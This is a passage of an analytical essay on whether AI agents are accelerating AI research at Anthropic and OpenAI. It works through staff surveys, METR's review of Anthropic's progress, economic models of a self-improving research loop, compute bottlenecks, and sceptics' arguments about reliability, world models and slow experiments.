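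OpenAI asked 101 research staff something more concrete: what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If a team of ten would rather lose four people than its agents, it apparently thinks six people with agents can do at least as much as ten without them. That implies a gain of about 1.7 times if all ten contribute equally, far below the 12 times in Anthropic's polls. These answers are still opinions about a hypothetical trade.

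Counting code is more objective, but the counts are hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. METR argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that researchers there may still be more than twice as productive. One reader of that piece guessed that AI needs 1.25 to 2.5 times as many lines of code as a person to do the same thing. If so, eight times as much code does only about three to six times as much.

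### From a faster researcher to faster progress

Even if the figure of 12 times is accurate, it would not mean that Anthropic's models improve 12 times as fast. Suppose an experiment takes ten days to program and then ten days to run on the company's chips. If AI makes the programming 12 times as fast, the whole experiment takes just under 11 days instead of 20, which is only about 1.8 times as fast.

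Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of the work that becomes 12 times as fast | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 3.8 times |
| 95% | 7.7 times |
| 100% | 12 times |

If AI did half the work instantly, research would still be only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and thinks computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease. In August 2026, its researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power also grew a lot in that time, so AI agents may not account for all of the increase.

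The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but in practice they adapt. A researcher who can easily get more programming done can write code that uses the chips more efficiently, or test an idea on a small model before starting a large run. Such changes make the overall speed-up larger than the formula predicts.

People do the most valuable tasks first, so the extra ones that AI makes possible tend to matter less, which also lowers the speedup. If a researcher's best task of the day is worth 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, then 12 tasks are worth only 3.1 times as much as the first. A researcher who truthfully reports doing 12 times as much could therefore be contributing only about three times as much to the next model.

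### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

To measure Anthropic's overall pace, METR started from the test scores of the company's models. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic provided benchmark results for released and unreleased models, as well as data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, code output and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, according to extracts published by Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic declined a few requests. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

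Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's capabilities index. When METR plotted the scores against time, the slope increased around October 2025 to 1.9 times its earlier value (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The scores include models that Anthropic had not released, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October. Including them affects the result, since an earlier estimate in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, made without the newest models, was 1.7. Mowshowitz says that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace.

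METR's overall judgement of a doubling covers well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval because METR is also unsure how to interpret the data, and its staff disagreed. METR had thought a clear speed-up unlikely beforehand. Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and progress also depends on computing power. The finding led some forecasters to shorten their timelines.

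Anthropic used more and more computing power for training, but it had been doing so before October 2025 too. Steady growth in compute can sustain a steady rate of progress, whereas a speed-up from compute alone would require faster growth, which METR ruled out as the cause. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but these cannot explain why it has lasted, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

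METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI is responsible for roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and AI's share has grown since.

The public has much better evidence for the 1.9 than for the 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the full report, which was about 100 pages long. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat reported. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

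METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too high. Factors other than AI may have contributed more than it thinks, and the index consists of tasks with checkable answers, where models improve fastest. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Naam similarly argues that much of the company's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the growth rates METR examined had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much models' practical effects were growing. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times and isn't confident about this.

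The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. On METR's central figures, AI by itself has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was, though the true figure could easily be above two.

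In August Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning line. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that the company based this declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

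On 5 November, McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. According to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote at the end of the month that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. He also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

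### Why OpenAI's figures show a smaller change

OpenAI has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the Epoch index. That is about 1.2 times Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the industry's best models, which looks like a much smaller acceleration than the 1.9 times at Anthropic.

Much of the gap could come from the choice of baseline. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while the OpenAI comparison measures one company against the industry's best models. For example, a company might improve by 10 points a year while the industry's best models improve by 14, and the company might then speed up to 19. It would be improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but only about 1.4 times as fast as the industry had been. If Anthropic was catching up, as Naam says, its progress would have looked something like this.

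The two periods in the OpenAI comparison also overlap. Epoch's average runs from late 2024 well into 2026, so it already includes many months of any recent speed-up. If the industry moved at OpenAI's 16.4 points a year in the later half of Epoch's period, it must have moved at 11.6 in the earlier half to average 14 overall. The acceleration would then be 1.4 times instead of 1.2.

METR's 1.9 also depends partly on models that had only just finished training. A series limited to released models would lag by the time the company takes to launch them. The two companies' indices may also differ because each company can choose its own tests, and a set with more mathematics and coding would probably show faster growth.

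The companies may also really be moving at different speeds. OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July, after the Hugging Face break-in, and put new restrictions on its Astra models on 7 August. In the following week, the computing power its reinforcement-learning work used on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, and researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models. But an interruption of a few weeks can explain only a small part of a difference measured over more than a year. Timing could matter more. Most of the growth in OpenAI's use of agents came after May, and models take months to develop, so if the agents are speeding up research there, much of the benefit may not have reached a finished model yet.

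Late in November OpenAI published another measure, perplexity, that does show a recent change. It describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads the figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. The figures improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model does better still.

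Perplexity leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, which include most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text. A company can also lower perplexity by training a larger model on more data, so even a real improvement would not prove that AI agents had sped up the research.

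## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

A tool that makes researchers twice as fast will keep progress accelerating only if the models it helps to build speed research up again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Economists compare these two effects with a standard model that they developed for research in general and now apply to AI.

### A model of the feedback loop

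The model tracks the quality of AI software, written A. One measure of A is how little computing it takes to train an AI system to a given level of performance. If the computing needed halves, A doubles. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026.

In the simplest version,

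growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β).

E is research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how fast they work, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays constant, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to 71% of what it was.

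When people do the research, research effort (E) grows only as fast as companies hire. When AI does it, a doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles too. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, and the increased difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 0.71. The product is 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, the factors are 1.62 and 0.5, which give a product of 0.81, so the next doubling takes about 123% as long as the last.

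Growth on fixed hardware therefore accelerates only if r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is greater than 1. Here is what the two cases look like if the first doubling takes six months:

| | r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) | r = 0.7 (λ = 0.7, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 7.4 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 4 years |
| Total time for ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement | 3.7 years | 15 years |

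With r = 0.7, the software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly. With r = 1.2, the doublings get so short that infinitely many fit into about seven and a half years. Software can't improve infinitely, so the model must stop being accurate before then. The acceleration is gentle at first, since the pace only doubles by the time the software is a thousand times better.

This simple version counts only the effect of AI researchers becoming cheaper to run. If they also become smarter, effort may rise faster than A, in which case r understates the strength of the loop.

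The loop may also start with a jump in speed. Suppose software quality has been doubling every six months, and automation then multiplies research effort by 100. With λ = 0.7, progress becomes 25 times as fast. If β is 1, progress then slows, returning to its old pace only when the software is about 46,000 times better. That improvement would have taken nearly eight years at the old pace, but here it takes a little over two. So a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still bring several years of progress very quickly, if research can use that much extra labour.

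### How researchers estimate r

The usual method estimates r from two growth rates. If A has grown at a steady rate while research effort was also growing, the gains from extra effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty. This happens when λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. For example, if software doubles every eight months and research effort doubles every twelve, r is 1.5.

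*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in an article for Epoch AI, applied historical data to three subfields of AI research and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had reached a similar conclusion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They think feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. The follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also considers the size of the initial jump and the distance to the limits of software. Both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same estimates, published by Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, so their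 agreement is not independent confirmation.

Cunningham and colleagues use rounder numbers and get a lower value of r. They assume that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and that research effort did too because staff and chips both grew at about that rate. This puts r at 1, on the borderline.

Both growth rates are uncertain. Published estimates of how fast AI software improves range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model. Research effort is even harder to measure, because it combines staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Each should count in proportion to what a company spends on it, but companies don't publish this breakdown. If effort tripled each year, r is about 0.4 with the slowest estimate of software progress and 2.1 with the fastest.

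### When computing power runs short

AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as chips to think with. If those are scarce, a million extra researchers may mostly be waiting for results. Economists represent this with a production function in which the inputs can replace each other more or less easily:

E = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is computing power for experiments, L is labour, human or AI, and w is the weight given to computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is above 1, a company can make up for scarce chips with more labour, for example by designing better experiments, but when σ is below 1, it soon needs more of both. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^w × L^(1−w).

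Suppose K stays fixed, the two inputs have equal weight, and research effort starts at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited AI labour can only double research effort. Once effort reaches such a ceiling, it can no longer grow to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, so progress slows whatever the value of r. The ceiling depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.9 with the same weights, it is 512 times the starting effort, which leaves room for a huge burst of progress before the slowdown.

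At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but the loop is weaker because labour is only part of the input. Growth accelerates only if λ × (1 − w) is greater than β, where w is the weight of computing power. In the example with r = 1.2, this requires w to be less than one sixth.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies spend their money. Their data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Over this period computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If computing power is a good substitute for employees, companies should have shifted strongly towards it. Whitfill and Wu found this shift. A 1% fall in the price of computing power relative to wages went with a 2.6% rise in computing power per employee, so they estimated σ at about 2.6.

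Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, counting how many experiments of near-frontier size each company could run instead of its raw computing power. A company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments, because a trick that works on a small model can fail on a big one. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more of these large experiments.

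The available data aren't enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs, though the two sources may define the categories differently. If the true ratio was constant, getting its value wrong would not affect the estimates, because the method uses only changes. If it varied, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that the number of such experiments never changed.

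In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck argument by saying that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more and more experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, better algorithms also make the frontier model more powerful, and an experiment at the new frontier uses just as much of the company's computing power as before. Who is right depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at full size. Researchers already predict some results from much smaller runs, and if AI gets better at this, the same chips will produce more research progress.

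Scale also matters because many algorithmic improvements seem to pay off only with more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that pretraining algorithms improved by about 2.5 times a year for frontier-size models but only 1.5 times for small ones. In an extreme case, once algorithms made full use of the available chips, better ones would not help until more chips arrived. Past estimates of r would then be too high for a loop on fixed hardware, because they come from years when training computing grew four- to fivefold annually. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because their employers wanted them, and might find other kinds if chips were scarce.

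### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking how much research effort must rise when models get slightly better. They measure ability with Epoch's capabilities index. Across past models, each additional point corresponds to roughly 15% more training compute. If better algorithms are as useful as more compute, improving algorithms by roughly 15% also adds a point.

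With r equal to 1, the loop sustains itself only if the extra point raises research effort by at least the same 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold gain in speed with Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and total research effort rises by less than staff speed does. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

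However, the conclusion depends on r. If software improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If research effort has recently grown fivefold a year while software still improves threefold, r is 0.7 and the threshold rises to about 23%. Faster growth in effort is quite plausible, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

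In polls at Anthropic in October, staff reported a twelvefold gain, which would imply a stronger loop. A true twelvefold gain over 16 points would be just about enough to reach the threshold. But the polls concerned a newer and more capable model, so the gain was spread over more points, and METR gave the polls very little weight. METR's own finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled doesn't settle the question either, because a large one-off boost from AI could produce that doubling.

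A self-sustaining loop might also improve only some abilities. It requires AI that is good at finding better algorithms, a task whose results a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such tasks, including coding and parts of mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a general one. AI could then improve quickly at algorithm design but slowly at jobs where data is scarce or results are hard to judge. Such AI would not be superintelligent, though it might discover more general ways of learning.

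### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues is the most prominent recent case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, co-wrote it, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. GovAI, the institute where Chan works, published a summary titled *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* on 28 September.

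Automated AI research could speed itself up through the loop described above. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Even at the present rate of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow another hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

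Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They calculate that if r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slows progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

That result depends on more than r. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, the pace rises tenfold only after nearly seven years, when the software is ten billion times better. To reach that pace in a year and a half, progress would have to start much faster or respond much more strongly to extra effort.

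The paper names four obstacles: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time. It describes the evidence on computing power as mixed. The supply of internet text, which models have relied on until now, will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers already get around this by having models learn from their own attempts, which are checked for correctness. The same method suits AI research, because an agent can change a training program and measure the result, whereas feedback in biology is slower and more expensive.

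By Amdahl's law, the tasks AI can't do limit the speed of AI research as a whole. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. The AI gets more done per chip on tasks it can already do, and it takes over some tasks that only people could do before. The second effect is crucial because the tasks depend on each other. If people have to do 20% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most five times as fast. If a hundredfold improvement in AI shrinks the human share to 2%, the limit rises to fifty times. How fast the human share would shrink is an open question, and the model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues also cite work by Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough produces an explosion despite such bottlenecks, but they acknowledge that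 there is no good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

Training runs are the clearest example of a slow step, since they can last three months or more. In the earlier example where automation multiplies effort by 100, software quality first doubles in about eight days. No company could train a new frontier model from scratch that quickly with today's methods. A company could keep improving an existing model after pretraining, or use better algorithms to shorten the runs, but nobody knows how much either would help.

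This delay is central to Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the "generation time", and argues that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if every generation takes three months, and successive generations are 2, 3, 4 and 5 times as good as the one before, the fourth is 120 times as good as the starting point after a year. But growth like this never becomes infinite, because each generation still takes three months.

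### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI agents would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks this would take very fast growth over a long period, and that the idea's leading philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, haven't given enough evidence to expect such growth. His reasons are that good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, hardware has physical limits, and large increases in computing power have often produced much smaller gains in performance.

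Research is well documented to get harder over time. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort, can still be high. Over about four decades, chip density doubled roughly 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was around 5. Chip progress didn't speed itself up, because denser chips don't do chip research. AI might do AI research, so evidence from other industries doesn't settle whether AI progress would speed itself up.

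Thorstad's point about performance also matches the data. Each extra point on Epoch's index requires a constant percentage increase in computing power, so a steady rise in the score requires exponential growth in computing power. The threshold of Cunningham and colleagues already accounts for this, and the loop can still accelerate if each point raises research productivity by a large enough percentage. Some small improvements in ability have a large effect, such as an improvement that lets an agent finish an experiment without help.

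Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. A software-only explosion would soon run out of computing power if Whitfill and Wu's estimate for frontier experiments is right, but not if their other estimate is, and the evidence doesn't strongly favour either. Thorstad therefore has good grounds for saying that nobody has shown an explosion to be likely. That falls well short of showing it to be unlikely, particularly now that AI does a measurable part of AI research. He also argues against a more extreme explosion than superintelligence within years would require. If AI were already close to superintelligence, a feedback loop that ran for only a few months might be enough.

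### How far a successful loop would get

Software can't improve forever on the same chips. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Other parts of AI software have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go, but as each part nears its limit, further gains have to come from the others.

Davidson and Houlden use human learning as one rough yardstick for how much more efficient AI training could become. A common estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over thirty years. If training a frontier model takes 10^27 operations, training could become a thousand times more efficient before it matched human learning. Estimates for the brain vary by several orders of magnitude, and evolution may not have found the best way to learn, so the possible gains could be much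 larger.

On the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use, a thousandfold gain in efficiency is worth about 45 points on Epoch's index. That is a little over three years of progress at the recent 14 points a year. A millionfold gain would be worth more than six years. How quickly AI could cover the first of these distances on fixed chips varies enormously with the assumptions:

| Assumptions, if software quality was doubling every six months | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
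|---|---|
| r = 1.2, no initial jump in effort | 3.7 years |
| r = 0.7, effort jumps 100-fold | 8 months |
| r = 1.2, effort jumps 100-fold | under 3 months |
| λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, but scarce computing power limits effort to twice its starting level | about 30 years |

If the limit is only a thousandfold away, the size of the initial jump matters more than whether r is above 1. Without a jump, the loop with r = 1.2 would be no faster than current progress, which also benefits from more chips every year. The shortest times are unrealistic if each step needs a long training run. If computing power limits research effort, software on fixed chips almost stops improving.

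Further progress would then depend on hardware. AI could help design better chips, and income from AI could pay for more of them. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, so this second loop is already running. But it depends on factories, power stations and data centres that usually take years to build.

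## Abilities, experiments and adoption that could take decades

Sceptics have other reasons besides slow construction to expect a late date. They argue that today's systems lack abilities that more training of the same kind won't supply, that much knowledge comes only from slow experiments, and that firms need decades to reorganise around a new technology. Missing abilities would delay superintelligence itself, while slow adoption would delay its effects. Slow experiments could delay either, depending on what a system must be able to do to count as superintelligent.

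### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, left Meta in November 2025 to found the company AMI Labs. He thinks large language models, the text-trained networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, won't lead to human-level intelligence. In October 2026 he told a conference in Seoul that these models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions, as Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*.

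*杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) gives the November 2026 version of one of LeCun's arguments, which compares the amount of text used to train a model with the amount of visual data a child receives. Developers train a large model on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At about three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 2 megabytes a second the optic nerve has carried about 115 terabytes to the child's brain. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence.

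The sums are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Most of what the eye sends is nearly the same from one moment to the next, while text is already condensed. People born blind grow up just as intelligent without that visual data. Leading developers also now train their models on images and on the models' own scored attempts at tasks, as well as text.

LeCun's argument about consequences is stronger. When someone asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many language models recommend walking because it is so close, even though the car has to get there too. In 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, LeCun argues that a language model picks the text that sounds most like a good plan, whereas a person pictures what would happen. He wants to replace language models' approach with a "world model", a system that predicts an abstract description of the next state of its surroundings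 and uses the predictions to compare possible actions.

According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he went further in February 2026, saying that agentic systems "cannot exist without predicting consequences of actions" and that language models cannot do this. That claim has failed, at least for software. By October, OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They may manage this without much foresight, because an agent that writes a program can run it, see what happens and try again, whereas a robot that drops a glass can't undo the damage.

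LeCun accepts that language models are strong at code, mathematics and law, where he thinks language itself supports the reasoning. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 therefore do not contradict his theory. But this concession also weakens the theory as a reason to expect superintelligence to arrive late, because AI research consists largely of code and mathematics.

He said in February that no robot can do what a cat can do, and that is still true. VLATest, a 2025 study, tested seven models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, and found that a change of lighting or camera angle could sharply lower their success rate. Work on the problem is at an early stage. LeWorldModel, a small world model published in March 2026, succeeded 96% of the time on simple control tasks such as pushing a block into position. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, NVIDIA software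 that puts physical robots through the same cycle of experiment and correction that software agents use. He calls it a crude self-improvement loop.

LeCun also predicted in June that by early 2027 everyone would see the need for a new approach, though perhaps nobody would have one yet. At the end of November he was still arguing against the industry's heavy reliance on larger text models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and badly on unfamiliar ones, and that they need to be combined with explicit symbolic rules. In 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, but measured abilities have risen steeply since then, so the limit was not where he thought. His remedy has done better, since in the Riemann proof a neural network wrote the argument and a symbolic program checked every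 step.

Even Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who thinks superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, told NDTV that AI abilities are still uneven, or "spiky". He said AI is in many ways already superintelligent in mathematics but still lacks parts of common sense. He expects its strategic thinking to improve if people give AI systems jobs such as running a company.

### Learning on the job, reliability and judgement

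A new employee usually becomes much more useful over the first six months by learning on the job. A language model can use the text in its context window, the limited amount it can consider at once, but ordinary use doesn't change its network. LeCun counts this lack of lasting memory among the main obstacles to human-like intelligence, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

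METR's time horizons have risen quickly, but they barely test this ability, because METR compares models with people who are also new to the project. A model could match newcomers on longer and longer tasks without ever becoming as capable as someone with experience on the project. Developers have partial substitutes for that experience. An agent can keep notes and read them later, and a company can retrain a model on records of past work so that every copy benefits. LeCun dismisses add-ons such as document search and tool use because they don't change how the model learns. They may still be enough for many jobs, but nobody has shown which jobs need more.

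Andrej Karpathy, who spent five years at Tesla working on self-driving cars, stresses reliability. In an October 2025 interview, quoted in the discussion thread *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, he said that each "nine" takes the same amount of work. Getting from 90% to 99% is as hard as getting to 90% in the first place, and 99.9% is as hard again. Long tasks need several nines. If a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, the chance of success is:

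| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% reliability would take roughly seven to ten years, which fits the decade he expected agents to need.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports him. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, leads a group that measured reliability separately from accuracy for models that three leading companies released over about two years. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he reports that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. His measures include whether an agent gives the same result every time, whether small changes in its surroundings disrupt it, whether it can tell that it has failed, and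 whether its failures are recoverable. Ten points can matter a lot near the top of the scale, since a rise from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of the failures, but even that would be only about half a nine in two years. OpenAI's task figures show a similar split, though METR's benchmarks barely do.

How much reliability matters depends on whether someone can check the result. Narayanan points out that an agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or might fail any task at random 30% of the time. He considers the second agent nearly useless for automation. But if a computer can check the answer, the second agent is better, because four independent attempts would produce at least one correct answer 99% of the time, while the first agent would keep failing the same tasks.

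Judging which questions matter is the hardest of these abilities to test. Narayanan considers creativity the clearest example of a task without checkable results. In July 2026 he said language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which scientists find surprising connections between unrelated fields, though he allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas. Within three months OpenAI's model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by linking known ideas in ways experts had not expected. His claim therefore looks too strong for mathematics, but it may hold for choosing problems, because the model did not have to find a question worth answering.

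The two trials in which the original researchers rejected the agents' results were part of an attempt by Kirgis and colleagues to test judgement directly. The group gives its agents a budget of a few thousand dollars and uses unpublished work so that the agents can't look up the answer.

These gaps are real, but they don't imply any particular date. Reasoning models were a single invention, and they roughly doubled the measured rate of progress. Learning on the job might need one more invention of that size, or several that nobody has thought of.

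### Experiments, trials and construction

Some questions can't be answered by thinking, however fast. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where he says the hard part is clinical trials that often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Industry estimates usually give 10 to 15 years for the whole path from first research to approval, with trials taking about half of that. The stage lengths in the table below are invented but realistic, and the third column assumes unlimited AI researchers.

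| Stage | Today | With very fast thinking | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 4 years | 1 year | Making and testing candidates |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 1 year | Waiting for harm to appear |
| Trials in people | 6 years | 5 years | Recruiting patients and following their health |
| Review by the regulator | 1 year | 6 months | Official questions and decisions |
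| Total | 12 years | 7.5 years | |

Design becomes four times as fast, but the whole process becomes only 1.6 times as fast. The trials get only slightly shorter because their length depends on the disease. An antibiotic trial may show a result within weeks, whereas a trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia has to follow healthy people for years.

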